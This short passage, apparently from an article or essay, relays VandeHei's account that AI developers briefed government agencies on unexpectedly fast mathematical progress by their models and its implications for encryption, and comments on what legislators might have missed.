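By VandeHei's account, the developers told the agencies about their unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics as well as its consequences for encryption. AI research depends heavily on mathematics and code, so that progress may have been an early sign that AI would speed up other research. Legislators who heard only about the weaknesses would have known that the government's encryption needed replacing, but not that the developers had underestimated their own models.
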